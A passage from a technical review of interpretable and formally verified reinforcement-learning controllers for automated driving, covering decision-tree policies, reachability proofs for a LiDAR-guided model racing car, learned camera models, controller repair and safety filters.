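To work out how to adjust the weights, the program treats the test as if it were still soft, which is called the straight-through trick. The ignored input's weight therefore keeps changing too, and the test can switch to that input later in training. The tree at the end of training is the same one that collected the reward, so it doesn't need a conversion that could worsen its performance.

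Each leaf contains a short linear formula. For car following, it might be "acceleration = 0.1 × gap − 0.5 × closing speed − 2". The designers decide in advance how many inputs a leaf may use. Only the actor is a tree; the critic is an ordinary network with two layers of 256 neurons.

### Checking the headline figures

Paleja and colleagues tested interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs) on four simulated driving tasks. In lane keeping, the tree steers a car along a curving lane using 12 inputs. The other three tasks take place on a single-lane ring road, a multi-lane ring road and a figure-of-eight with a crossing in the middle. In these, the tree drives one car among 13 or 21 simulated human drivers, and the reward depends on how close the average speed of all the traffic is to a target.

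The table compares ICCTs that use two inputs per leaf, trees trained with DAGGER to imitate a network, and the best of three networks of different sizes. Parameter counts are in brackets.

| Task | ICCT | Copied tree | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 458.5 (125) | 395.2 (46) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Single-lane ring | 121.9 (125) | 121.5 (46) | 121.8 (151) |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,249.4 (122) | 1,239.5 (3,266) |
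| Figure-of-eight | 1,088.6 (125) | 1,113.8 (46) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

According to the paper's abstract, ICCTs match or outperform the alternatives "by up to 33%" in driving, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks. The 33% applies only to the multi-lane ring, and it compares the tree with the average of the three networks, which scored 646, 1,012 and 1,240. The tree beats the best of them by about 3%. The parameter ratio uses the largest network, which has 83,458 parameters and didn't score highest. The highest-scoring network has about 16 times as many parameters as the tree in the table.

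A low parameter count doesn't make a controller readable. In lane keeping, a network with 127 parameters scored 474.7, higher than the 125-parameter ICCT, but it lacked the readable structure of a tree.

Simpler leaves made the tree easier to read but lowered its lane-keeping score. The tree scored 374 with a fixed steering angle at each leaf, 438 with one input per leaf, 459 with two, and 477 with all twelve, which was practically the same as the best network. Using two inputs per leaf instead of twelve therefore lowered the score by about 4%.

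Copying the network sometimes worked better than training a tree directly. The copied tree had the highest score of any controller on the figure-of-eight, and a tree fitted to plain recordings of the network scored highest on the single-lane ring. In lane keeping, however, a tree fitted to plain recordings scored −359 even with 256 leaves, while DAGGER, which queries the network repeatedly, produced a 16-leaf tree that scored 395.

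Paleja and colleagues also ran an ICCT in the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The tree controlled one of 14 robot cars on a figure-of-eight track while a screen highlighted the branch in use. They report no measurements from this demonstration, so it shows that the tree can control a physical robot in traffic but not how well it drives.

### Readable trees that change lanes unsafely

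Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, then used a simulated four-lane stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan with several ramps. The reward included penalties for short gaps, emergency braking and unsafe lane changes. After training, the researchers counted these events over ten test drives.

| Controller | Reward | Unsafe lane changes |
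|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, 1 input per leaf | 879 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, 2 inputs per leaf | 900 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 input per leaf | 859 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 inputs per leaf | 911 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, 1 input per leaf | 872 | 9 |
| Network, 46 parameters | 907 | 13 |
| Network, 862 parameters | 901 | 0 |
| Network, 71,426 parameters | 897 | 3 |

The best tree did very well, and none of the trees braked hard or collided, whereas the largest network braked hard twice and collided once. But four of the five trees changed lanes unsafely, including the simplest ones. A person can read a two-leaf tree in seconds, but such a tree may be too crude to drive safely in four lanes of traffic.

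The reward hardly reflected these errors. The network with 13 unsafe lane changes received a slightly higher reward than the one with none. Ten drives per controller is a small sample, but a developer choosing between those two networks by reward would have picked the one that made unsafe lane changes.

Paleja and colleagues also tested whether people can follow a tree. They gave 34 people an ICCT, the same rules written out as text, and a neural network, and had them calculate each controller's output by hand. Participants were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were much faster with either the tree or the text than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. Neither repeated trials nor a picture of the traffic improved their performance.

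This shows that people can work out what a tree will do in a given situation. They were not asked to spot a dangerous rule, which is harder and matters more to an assessor.

### Proofs about trees

Trees are also easier to verify than networks. Each leaf applies to a box-shaped region of inputs, such as "gap over 40 m, closing speed over 10 m/s". To find the highest acceleration the tree can command when a pedestrian is within 5 metres, a program can skip every leaf whose box contains no such situation and find the maximum of the formula in each of the others. Because the formulas are linear, the maximum is always at a corner of the box. Paleja and colleagues show that the work grows only in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of inputs. For neural networks, the worst-case difficulty can grow exponentially with size.

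Checking the decision tree covers only the commands it gives. Whether the car stops in time also depends on its speed, brakes and tyres, so a proof of safety needs a model of how the car moves.

Bastani and colleagues proved a property of this stronger kind for a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player must keep it from hitting the floor. VIPER copied a network into a 31-node tree, and the network and the tree both played perfectly in tests. But a proof tool found that the tree could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle swung back and forth and might miss it.

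The original network did not fail in this case, so copying it into a tree had introduced the error, which ordinary testing had not revealed. The researchers located the bad decision and added a check at the top of the tree that triggers a safer action. They then reran the proof and established in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) combined decision-tree extraction and formal verification in one pipeline for driving in *Can you trust your autonomous car?*. They trained a network by RL, using safety distances to make it drive safely, and then extracted a decision tree with a method designed to preserve safety. They report that the tree was safer than the original network.

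Schmidt and colleagues also proved that the policy avoids all catastrophic events, but only for *linearised* dynamics. Linearising replaces the equations of motion with simpler ones that are accurate near a chosen operating condition. A car that brakes hard while swerving can behave quite differently from the linearised model.

### Inputs, size and jerky control

All these trees need inputs that people can interpret. "Gap over 40 m" is a useful test, but "pixel 4,102 is brighter than 0.6" is not. In Pong, the network that Bastani and colleagues copied used screen images, while their tree used positions and speeds extracted from those images. A car with a tree policy would similarly need a perception network to supply the gap and closing speed, perhaps through a decoded map like that of Chen and colleagues.

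The perception network would remain opaque. If it misses the stationary queue, the repaired car-following tree accelerates or holds its speed, as its rules prescribe. Any proof about the tree assumes that the perception network reports the gap correctly.

A tree's rules can be hard to understand even when its inputs have clear names. On the single-lane ring, the tree receives the position and speed of all 22 vehicles. An engineer could read a test on the position of car 9 but might not know why that car matters.

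A tree's size can also make it hard to read. A full tree of depth two has 4 leaves, but one of depth seven has 128 and one of depth ten has 1,024. The tree that Bastani and colleagues built to copy a controller for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes, more than the number of parameters in Ivanov and colleagues' racing-car network.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the tests that led to an action, even in a huge tree, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. Large trees are therefore still useful for investigating a single decision, and Paleja and colleagues note that experts can also verify them and read them in parts. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a single tree for a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions, becomes too large to explain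 anything, and proposes a hierarchy of smaller trees instead.

Paleja and colleagues sketch a procedure that adds levels to an ICCT after release when driving conditions differ from those in training. The procedure also adjusts the existing thresholds, so an assessor would have to reread the whole tree after each update.

Two recent distillation studies address other practical problems, though neither involved driving. In a student project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) copied a network that balances a pole on a moving cart into a tree of depth seven. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test runs. To keep the tree that small, they had to add an input combining the pole's angle with its rate of rotation, because a tree that tests one quantity at a time needs many tests to approximate such a combination. Finding the right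 combination took knowledge of the physics.

The tree also pushed the cart rapidly back and forth, whereas the network had applied force smoothly. The repaired car-following tree has the same defect. At gaps over 40 metres, it brakes hard when the closing speed is just above 10 m/s and accelerates when it is just below, so the car could alternate between the two. An ICCT reduces this problem because the formula in each leaf changes the action gradually, but the action can still jump when the controller switches from one leaf to another.

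VIPER also needs continued access to the original network, which a team with only driving logs may not have. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents a method that works from a fixed set of recordings and gives extra weight to situations where the choice of action matters most. It produces a simple policy, such as a single linear formula. In tests on standard control problems and financial trading, it outperformed plain imitation on some tasks, but it learns nothing about situations outside the recordings.

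## Formal verification of a neural-network racing car

Neural networks lack the box-shaped leaves that make decision trees easy to verify. In 2019, Ivanov and colleagues tested how well proof tools could nonetheless verify networks that control a racing car, and whether a successful proof would predict how a real car behaves. Proof tools have become much faster since then, but the study remains useful because the researchers also used the verified networks to drive a real car along a corridor.

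The car is a one-tenth-scale model built for the F1/10 racing competition. Ten times a second, its network converts LiDAR readings into a steering angle of up to 15 degrees left or right. The throttle is fixed, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The track is a square of corridors with 90-degree right turns.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks with two actor-critic algorithms, DDPG and TD3, a later version of DDPG that uses two critics to make training more stable. The reward was 10 points for each step without a crash, minus 0.05 times the square of the steering angle, and −100 for a crash. The crash penalty equals the reward for one second of driving. The steering term encourages smooth steering, partly to make the proof easier.

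The proof had to show that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the corridor keeps its 0.3-metre distance from the walls for seven seconds. In that time the car takes the first turn and gets about halfway along the next corridor.

### Following every starting position at once

A test drive covers one starting position, and the strip contains infinitely many. Reachability analysis covers them all by computing *reachable sets*. A reachable set contains every state the car could be in at a given time. Here the state is four numbers: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. Each step of the analysis covers a tenth of a second:

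1. Take the set of states the car could be in now.
2. Use a model of the sensor to work out the range of each LiDAR reading over that set.
3. Work out the range of steering angles the network could output for those readings.
4. Use a model of the vehicle to move the whole set forward by a tenth of a second.
5. Check the new set against the walls, and start again from it.

Seven seconds take 70 such steps. The vehicle model is a set of four equations, in which x and y are the position, v is the speed, θ the heading and δ the wheel angle:

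- rate of change of x = v cos θ
- rate of change of y = v sin θ
- rate of change of θ = (v / 0.45) tan δ
- rate of change of v = 1.633 (2.4 − v)

The 0.45 is the distance between the axles in metres. The equations ignore sideways slip, which is small at this speed.

Tools cannot compute the exact reachable set for equations like these, so they compute a larger set, called an over-approximation, that is certain to contain the exact one. If the larger set stays clear of the walls, so does the car, but if it touches a wall, the result is inconclusive, because the car might crash or the set might be too large.

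Such a set can grow quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a controller halves the car's distance d from the centre line at every step, so that the next value is d − 0.5d. If d starts between −10 and 10 cm, it will be between −5 and 5 cm after one step. A crude tool bounds the two terms separately, as if they were independent. The first term lies between −10 and 10 cm and the second between −5 and 5 cm, so the tool computes a range of −15 to 15 cm. After ten steps, the computed range extends 5.8 metres either way, far beyond the walls, although the car is almost exactly on the centre line.

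One remedy is to split the starting range. If the tool divides it into twenty strips 1 cm wide and treats each separately, the range it computes after the first step is −5.5 to 5.5 cm, close to the true one, but it now has twenty problems to solve. Another remedy is to keep track of how the numbers depend on each other. Ivanov and colleagues used both. Their tool, Verisig, rewrites the network as if it were part of the physical system and passes the combined system to a program called Flow\*, which describes each set with polynomials.

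The LiDAR made verification harder than the network did. In an empty corridor, each reading is the distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the ray's angle to the perpendicular. If the wall is 0.75 metres away, the reading is 4.32 metres for a ray at 80 degrees and 4.79 metres at 81 degrees, so one degree of uncertainty about the car's heading becomes almost half a metre of uncertainty in the reading. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, depending on where the car is within the set of possible states. The tool has to follow both cases, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

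### Which networks passed

The full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, of which the researchers used 21, 41 or 61. Their networks had two layers of 64 or 128 neurons.

| Algorithm | Neurons per layer | Rays | Networks | Proofs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 | 98 of 100 strips |
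| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| TD3 | 64 and 128 | 61 | 2 | 0 |

Seven of the 16 networks passed completely. The tool crashed on one and had not finished verifying seven others after ten hours on the narrowest strips. For the 64-neuron network with 41 rays, two strips were still unfinished after 24 hours, leaving 4 mm of the starting range unproven. Verification was therefore limited to about 40 rays, less than 4% of a full scan.

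The proofs also took a lot of computing time. Verisig started with strips 0.5 cm wide, then used 0.2 cm and 0.1 cm strips if the wider ones failed. The first DDPG network needed 0.2 cm strips, which meant 100 separate proofs averaging 4,126 seconds each. Verifying seven seconds of driving therefore took about 115 hours of computing, although an 80-core machine could run many of the proofs at the same time.

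Analysing the network took only 355 of those 4,126 seconds. Across all the completed proofs, it took roughly 10% of the time, and the rest was spent on the car and especially the LiDAR model. A faster method for analysing networks would therefore have saved little time.

### Nine safe runs, then none

Ivanov and colleagues next tested the twelve 21-ray networks in a real corridor with the same dimensions as the modelled one. Each network made ten seven-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten more with them uncovered. The table shows in how many of each ten runs the car avoided hitting a wall.

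| Network | Proof | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64 × 64, controller 1 | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG 64 × 64, controller 2 | Yes | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG 64 × 64, controller 3 | No | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128 × 128, controllers 1–3 | No | 10, 7, 9 | 8, 4, 0 |
| TD3 64 × 64, controllers 1–3 | Yes | 8, 10, 10 | 9, 9, 9 |
| TD3 128 × 128, controllers 1–2 | Yes | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |
| TD3 128 × 128, controller 3 | No | 9 | 9 |

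With the surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe, or 91%. With them uncovered, 76 were safe, or 63%.

The first controller in the table has a complete proof, and it crashed in every uncovered run. The proof is correct, but it covers only the combinations of readings that the corridor's geometry can produce from positions the car can reach. When a shiny surface deflects a laser beam, no light returns to the sensor, and the reading is the same as if nothing were there. A scan with several such readings near a corner matches no position in the modelled corridor, so the proof does not cover the steering angle the network outputs for it.

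The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between behaviour in a model and behaviour in reality. A proof cannot close it, because the proof takes the model as given.

Ivanov and colleagues write that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in the covered corridor, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. With the surfaces covered, the seven networks with a proof were safe in 91% of runs and the five without one in 90%. With the surfaces uncovered, the rates were 67% and 58%. The networks without a proof may have been just as safe in the model, since an unfinished proof is not evidence of danger.

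The training algorithm was a much better predictor of safety. In the uncovered corridor, TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG networks in 22 of 60. The difficulty of the proof may also have been a predictor. The five TD3 networks that passed did so with 0.5 cm strips, while the two DDPG networks needed 0.2 cm strips. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the need for narrower strips as a sign that a network is sensitive to small changes in its input. There are too few networks to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of this sensitivity.

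Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays at random around the turn. Four networks then stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten runs in the real uncovered corridor. The missing rays therefore explain the failures well, but the researchers could not train a network that handled missing rays.

### Putting the reflections into the model

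In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) included the fault in the model and repeated the proof for the same car, using the scans from the original experiments.

They kept the geometric formula for an ideal reading and added a small network that predicts, from the car's position and the ideal scan, which rays will be lost. The model sets those rays to the maximum range and leaves the others unchanged. To train the small network, they marked a real ray as lost if its reading differed from the ideal one by more than a chosen threshold. They also gave the car a denoiser, which tries to turn a faulty scan back into an ideal one before it reaches the steering network. With these additions, they proved that the car navigates the corridor safely under the kind of noise that had accompanied the crashes.

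This is progress, since the old proof covered no reflections. But the new proof depends on a network that learned where rays go missing in one corridor. If someone hangs a framed poster there, the network's predictions may be wrong, and a different building needs new recordings. Waite and colleagues evaluate the noise model statistically, by comparing the steering it leads to with the steering on real scans. The proof does not yet account for the remaining error, which they leave to future work.

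The property originally proved covers only walls, so even with a better sensor model, a car that runs into a pedestrian in the middle of the corridor satisfies it. In *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out that the racing controller was not trained for a second car or a bystander who steps onto the track, and would not react properly to either. They propose using the same LiDAR for a separate obstacle check while the car drives.

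### Half a second for a cruise controller

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2019. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, present one of the newest, CLIPPER.

CLIPPER first uses a quick method that computes one box of states after another. If the boxes become too large, it treats several time steps as a single long calculation that alternates between the network and the vehicle equations. It bounds each curved function above and below by linear functions, then rewrites these bounds in terms of the starting state. In the invented example above, a method of this kind would simplify d − 0.5d to 0.5d, so the range would shrink as it should.

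If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem by dividing either the range of a state variable, including its range partway through the drive, or the range of a neuron's input. It estimates which split would tighten the bounds most, and a graphics processor handles many of the pieces at once.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for tools that verify neural-network controllers. They report that it solved ten, while the next best tool, CORA, solved eight. In four of the 12 problems the property is false, and a tool is credited with solving them if it computes the reachable sets. The property is true in the other eight, and CLIPPER proved it in six of them.

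One of these was adaptive cruise control, in which two cars travel at 30 to 32 m/s, between 79 and 100 metres apart, and the one in front brakes. The property to prove is that, for five seconds, the gap stays at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. CLIPPER proved it in 0.5 seconds. CORA took 60 seconds, and another competitor reached no result.

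This time is not directly comparable with the 115 hours because the problems are very different. The cruise controller is a network with 20 neurons per layer that receives five exact numbers, such as the gap and its own speed. It does not use LiDAR, and handling LiDAR accounted for most of the work on the racing car. The competition defines its problems in continuous time, but Akinwande and colleagues converted them to discrete time steps, here a tenth of a second long, so the proof does not cover the moments between steps.

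System size also remains a limit. The two largest problems in the set have 12 state variables each. CLIPPER computed reachable sets for one, an aircraft whose property is false, and got no result for the other, a quadrotor. The largest systems for which it proved a property have six. Describing the position, speed and heading of ten other cars on a street takes 40 variables, and pedestrians would add more.

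### Replacing the camera with a learned model

LiDAR readings in an empty corridor can be calculated with a formula, but camera images cannot, so a proof about a camera-driven car needs a substitute for the camera. Several groups now train a network to generate the image that the camera would produce in a given state. The proof tool can then analyse the whole control loop, because the image generator, the controller and the vehicle model are all mathematical functions.

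*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), by the team behind CLIPPER, applies this method to emergency braking. A simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and a controller trained with DDPG sets the brakes 20 times a second. The researchers divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and, for each cell, tried either to prove that the car always stops in time or to find a case where it doesn't.

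An earlier method, using greyscale images from an existing image generator, left 38% of the cells unsettled. The new procedure settled all of them with the same generator. It first looked for crashes by simulation. For the remaining cells, it computed reachable sets forwards from the start and, where these were too loose, also worked backwards from the collision. It proved 6,536 cells safe. In each of the other 3,464, it found at least one start that ends in a collision, so the system is far from safe, although some of these starts may be too close for any controller to stop. The work took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, nearly all of it on cells that the earlier method could not settle.

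For colour images, the team trained its own generator and has settled over 80% of the cells so far. It replaced the original distance-estimating network with a simpler one that is easier to verify. The original large network had an average error of 0.17 metres on test images, but only 10 cells passed in ten hours of computing. With a smaller network of the simpler type, 120 cells passed, but the error was 0.38 metres. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

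Researchers disagree about which inputs the image generator should take. In earlier work, it took random numbers along with the state, so that the same state could produce different images. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that this harms verification. The random numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range to allow, and a wide range produces images that no camera would. Their generator produces exactly one image per state. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model leaves out the variation in lighting and weather that makes the problem hard. Their own generator has a few extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range.

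Geng and colleagues also train their generator to be most accurate in the parts of an image that affect the controller's action. They find these parts by covering patches of real images and checking whether the action changes, then give errors there more weight. A second term in the training loss penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and real images. In a simulated braking task, the brake command for generated images differed from the command for real ones by an average of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

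The braking task was still hard to verify. The car started 6 to 8 metres from a stopped vehicle at about 6 m/s, and the strength of its brakes could vary. It had to stop within 3.5 metres of the vehicle without hitting it. After 800 seconds of computing, the best of the eight methods compared left about 56% of the starting conditions undecided.

All these proofs assume that the controller would respond to the generated images as it would to any image the real camera might produce in the same state. The evidence for this is an average over test images from a simulator. Akinwande and colleagues' generators scored 0.71 for greyscale and 0.82 for colour, on a scale where 1 means identical in structure. Both teams state that their guarantees hold only for the substitute system.

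A model can also be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare cases. The geometric LiDAR model was accurate for most rays, but the car crashed because of the few that went missing. Glare from low sun on a wet road could similarly disrupt a camera, and a generator trained on images without glare will not reproduce it.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

Penalizing large steering angles was a crude way to make the racing networks easier to verify. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) makes verifiability a direct goal of training.

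Ordinary training passes one state at a time through the actor. Their method passes a small box around the state, which contains every measurement the sensor could deliver if each reading is off by at most ε. The program computes a set that encloses all the actions the network could choose within that box. In the simpler version of the method, training then tries to increase

value of the central action − (η/ε) × ln(width of the action set)

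The first term is the usual one. The second rewards the network for responding in nearly the same way to all the measurements in the box, and η sets the weight of this reward. Because of the logarithm, halving the set's width adds the same bonus whether the set was wide or narrow.

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task, two simulated quadrotors and a balancing pendulum, using networks with layers of 64 and 32 neurons. They could verify the resulting controllers for measurement errors up to nine times larger than with the other training methods. Proofs were also faster. On the navigation task, CORA took 423 seconds to verify a normally trained network and 2 seconds to verify one trained with the new method. Two other tools could verify only the second network.

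Some of the networks compared had been trained on deliberately corrupted measurements, a common way to make a controller robust. They performed well under the kind of disturbance used in training, but their guaranteed worst-case performance, which covers every possible disturbance of the given size, was no better than that of ordinary networks.

The simpler version of the method takes up to about twice as long to train. It also makes the controller more cautious, and one quadrotor reached its target height more slowly than it would have with ordinary training.

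The method would probably not have saved the racing car, because it suits small errors in all readings, whereas reflections cause large errors in a few. A lost ray changes a reading from perhaps 1 metre to 5. A box wide enough to include that error for every ray would contain nearly every possible scan, and a network that responds to all of them in the same way cannot steer round a corner.

Wendl and colleagues accept that their guarantees may fail if the model does not match the real system. They point to *reachset conformance*, which means choosing a model whose reachable sets contain all the measurements recorded on the real system. In the uncovered corridor, this check would have shown within the first few scans that the LiDAR model was wrong, but it can only reveal faults that occur during recording.

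### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, the developer has to change the controller. Blocking the last action before the collision is often useless, because the car may already be going too fast to stop. Retraining can remove one failure and introduce another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) proposes ReachECO, a method that uses the failed proof to locate the repair.

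ReachECO computes reachable sets forwards until one contains an unsafe state, say at step 12. It then looks for a different action at that step that would avoid that state. If even full braking is not enough, it goes back to step 11 and looks for an action that leaves a safe choice in every state that could follow. It continues backwards until it finds a repair or reaches the start. Two repairs may require different actions in the same situation, so a solver searches for one controller that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original.

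This works because the controllers divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take a single fixed action in each. RL can train them, and they run as circuits made of small lookup tables. A repair changes the action in particular cells and leaves the others unchanged, much like editing one leaf of a decision tree. But the controllers are not as readable as a small tree. One that docks a simulated spacecraft has more than 300 million cells, of which ReachECO changed 3,309.

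Kresse and colleagues applied the method to five cruise controllers that must not hit a car travelling ahead at constant speed. It repaired all five, taking about 19 seconds each when given only the rule that collisions were forbidden. The repairs changed the action in about 13% of the cells, mostly close to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable. Performance also improved, with the average reward rising from 2,434 to 3,861. For comparison, the researchers trained the original controllers further with a safety-based reward, but none became completely safe, even in tests.

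The repaired controllers are also safe for an unlimited time, not just for seven seconds, because at some step the new reachable set lies entirely within the states already covered. The car can reach no new states after that, so the tool can stop.

In another test, a simulated car drove 1,000 times without an unsafe event, but the proof failed after three steps. ReachECO fixed the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the test drives had almost never visited. The proof then succeeded, but Kresse and colleagues cannot say whether the danger was real but too rare to show up in 1,000 drives, or the over-approximation had made the reachable set too large.

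If ReachECO finds no repair, it reports the result as unknown. The search takes a lot of computation when the mistake lies many steps before the collision. The test systems also have few state variables. The cruise controller's are the gap and the relative speed, and the method assumes both are exact. If a sensor fault like the missing LiDAR rays made the gap look larger than it is, the controller would look up the wrong cell and might accelerate, even though the action in the correct cell had been verified.

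## Safety filters that correct the controller's actions

The proofs above concern the controller itself, so they get harder as the network grows, and engineers have to repeat them whenever its parameters change. A safety filter is a small program between the controller and the vehicle that checks each proposed action during the drive and corrects or replaces any that would break a constraint. Engineers then only need to prove that the filter lets no unacceptable action through, and that proof holds however large the network is and even if it is still learning.

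The arrangement is not specific to neural networks. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, describes how the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a simpler one, based on the older 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits. Waymo's robotaxis also have an onboard layer that validates planned trajectories.

### A braking limit from one inequality

The filter needs a rule for judging an action in the current state. This rule often comes from a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the vehicle is safe.

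Here is an invented example. A car drives at v = 20 m/s behind another that holds a steady 15 m/s. The designer wants the gap d to be at least 5 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds, so

h = d − 5 − 1.5v

At a gap of 45 metres, h is 45 − 5 − 30 = 10. Requiring h ≥ 0 would not be enough, because the filter would do nothing until h reached zero, when it may be too late to brake. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall:

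dh/dt + 0.5h ≥ 0

When h is 10, it may fall by at most 5 per second. When h is 5, it may fall by at most 2.5 per second, and at zero it may not fall at all. A car that always satisfies this condition can approach h = 0 but never cross it. The designer chooses the factor 0.5, and a larger factor lets the car brake later and harder.

The next step is to turn the condition into a limit on the acceleration a. The gap changes at 15 − 20 = −5 m/s and the speed changes at a, so dh/dt = −5 − 1.5a. Substituting this gives

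a ≤ (0.5h − 5) / 1.5

At a gap of 45 metres, the limit is 0, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 40 metres, h is 5 and the limit is −1.67 m/s², so the car must brake at 1.67 m/s² or harder. If the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 45 metres, the filter replaces this with 0. If the network outputs braking of 3 m/s² at 40 metres, the filter changes nothing.

With steering and several constraints, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the action that satisfies all the constraints and differs least from the proposed one. This is usually a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared difference subject to linear constraints. A computer can solve a small one in well under a millisecond.

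### Masking, replacing and projecting

Moving a proposal to the nearest acceptable action is called *projection*. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues distinguish projection from two other methods in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In *replacement*, the filter discards an unacceptable proposal and executes some other safe action, such as full braking. In *masking*, the filter removes unacceptable options before the policy chooses.

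Masking suits a policy that picks one of five manoeuvres, because the filter can test all five and rule out "change to the left lane" when a car is alongside. Projection may not work for such a policy, since no manoeuvre is obviously the nearest to another. For continuous steering and acceleration, computing the full set of safe actions can take too long, so replacing an unsafe action with a prepared manoeuvre may be the only practical option.

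Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods with several RL algorithms on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small quadrotor. All the methods kept both systems safe, and replacement, the simplest method, gave the best average performance. Training also went better when the reward included a penalty for each intervention. Neither task involves traffic, so the ranking may not hold for driving.

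The filter may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Like the offline proofs, this guarantee depends on the model. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe RL cannot be applied without a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the vehicle and its surroundings.

### When the brakes cannot do what the filter asks

Suppose the car-following filter recalculates once a second, and the road is so icy that the car can brake at only 1 m/s². When the gap is 45 metres, the filter lets the car hold its speed. A second later the gap is 40 metres, and the filter requires braking at 1.67 m/s². No available action satisfies this condition, so the optimisation problem has no solution.

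The car's best option is to brake at 1 m/s². Even so, h falls below zero after two seconds and reaches about −1.1. If the car ahead keeps to 15 m/s, the gap never drops below 27.5 metres and the cars do not collide. But safety is no longer guaranteed, and if the car ahead also starts braking at 1 m/s², they collide eight seconds later.

A second earlier, at 45 metres, full braking would still have kept h above 3.8. The filter did not require this because its condition concerns only how fast h is falling at that moment. Real filters recalculate ten or more times a second, which helps but doesn't remove the problem. In this example, even a filter that updated continuously would eventually require slightly more than 1 m/s².

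The filter lacks *recursive feasibility*, the property that if an acceptable action exists now, one will exist at every later step. Designers can obtain it with a *backup manoeuvre* that the car can always carry out, such as full braking to a standstill. The filter then accepts an action only if the backup would still be safe afterwards. At 45 metres on the icy road, it would simulate one more second at constant speed followed by full braking, calculate that h drops to −1.1, and reject the proposed action. When the filter accepts an action, the backup it checked is available at the next step, so it always has a safe option.

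This works only if the filter has accurate information about how slippery the road is. A filter can also make the car too cautious, as Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. They simulated a car on a five-lane road with a clear lane ahead and another vehicle in the next lane. The main controller, which used MPC, drove straight on, and the backup was a move to an empty lane further over. Two filters made the car change lanes anyway, because their test of safety was whether the car could still complete the backup. One was a backup CBF, which projects actions, and the other was model predictive shielding, which accepts an action or switches to the backup. Over five trials, they left the controller's actions unchanged only 61% and 68% of the time.

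A third filter, gatekeeper, never intervened. It searches for the longest time the main controller can continue before switching to the backup, instead of testing only a switch at the next step. Its advantage disappears if the search covers too short a period. Like the other two filters, it depends on an accurate model and a well-chosen backup.

### Filtering sixteen cars on a roundabout

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), by Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, is the most detailed recent test of these ideas in driving. They simulated a roundabout with 16 cars and an intersection with 12, both copied from real sites in Aachen. Every car ran the same RL policy and shared its position, speed and route with the others by radio. Every tenth of a second, the policy output a proposed speed and steering angle for each car.

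Their filter predicts where each car would go if it braked at up to 6 m/s² until it stopped, while steering along its route. At 50 km/h this takes up to 26 steps, or 2.6 seconds. The filter finds the smallest spare clearance B that would occur along the way, after subtracting a required 10 cm to other cars and 2 cm to the lane boundaries. It then requires

B at the next step ≥ (1 − λ) × B now

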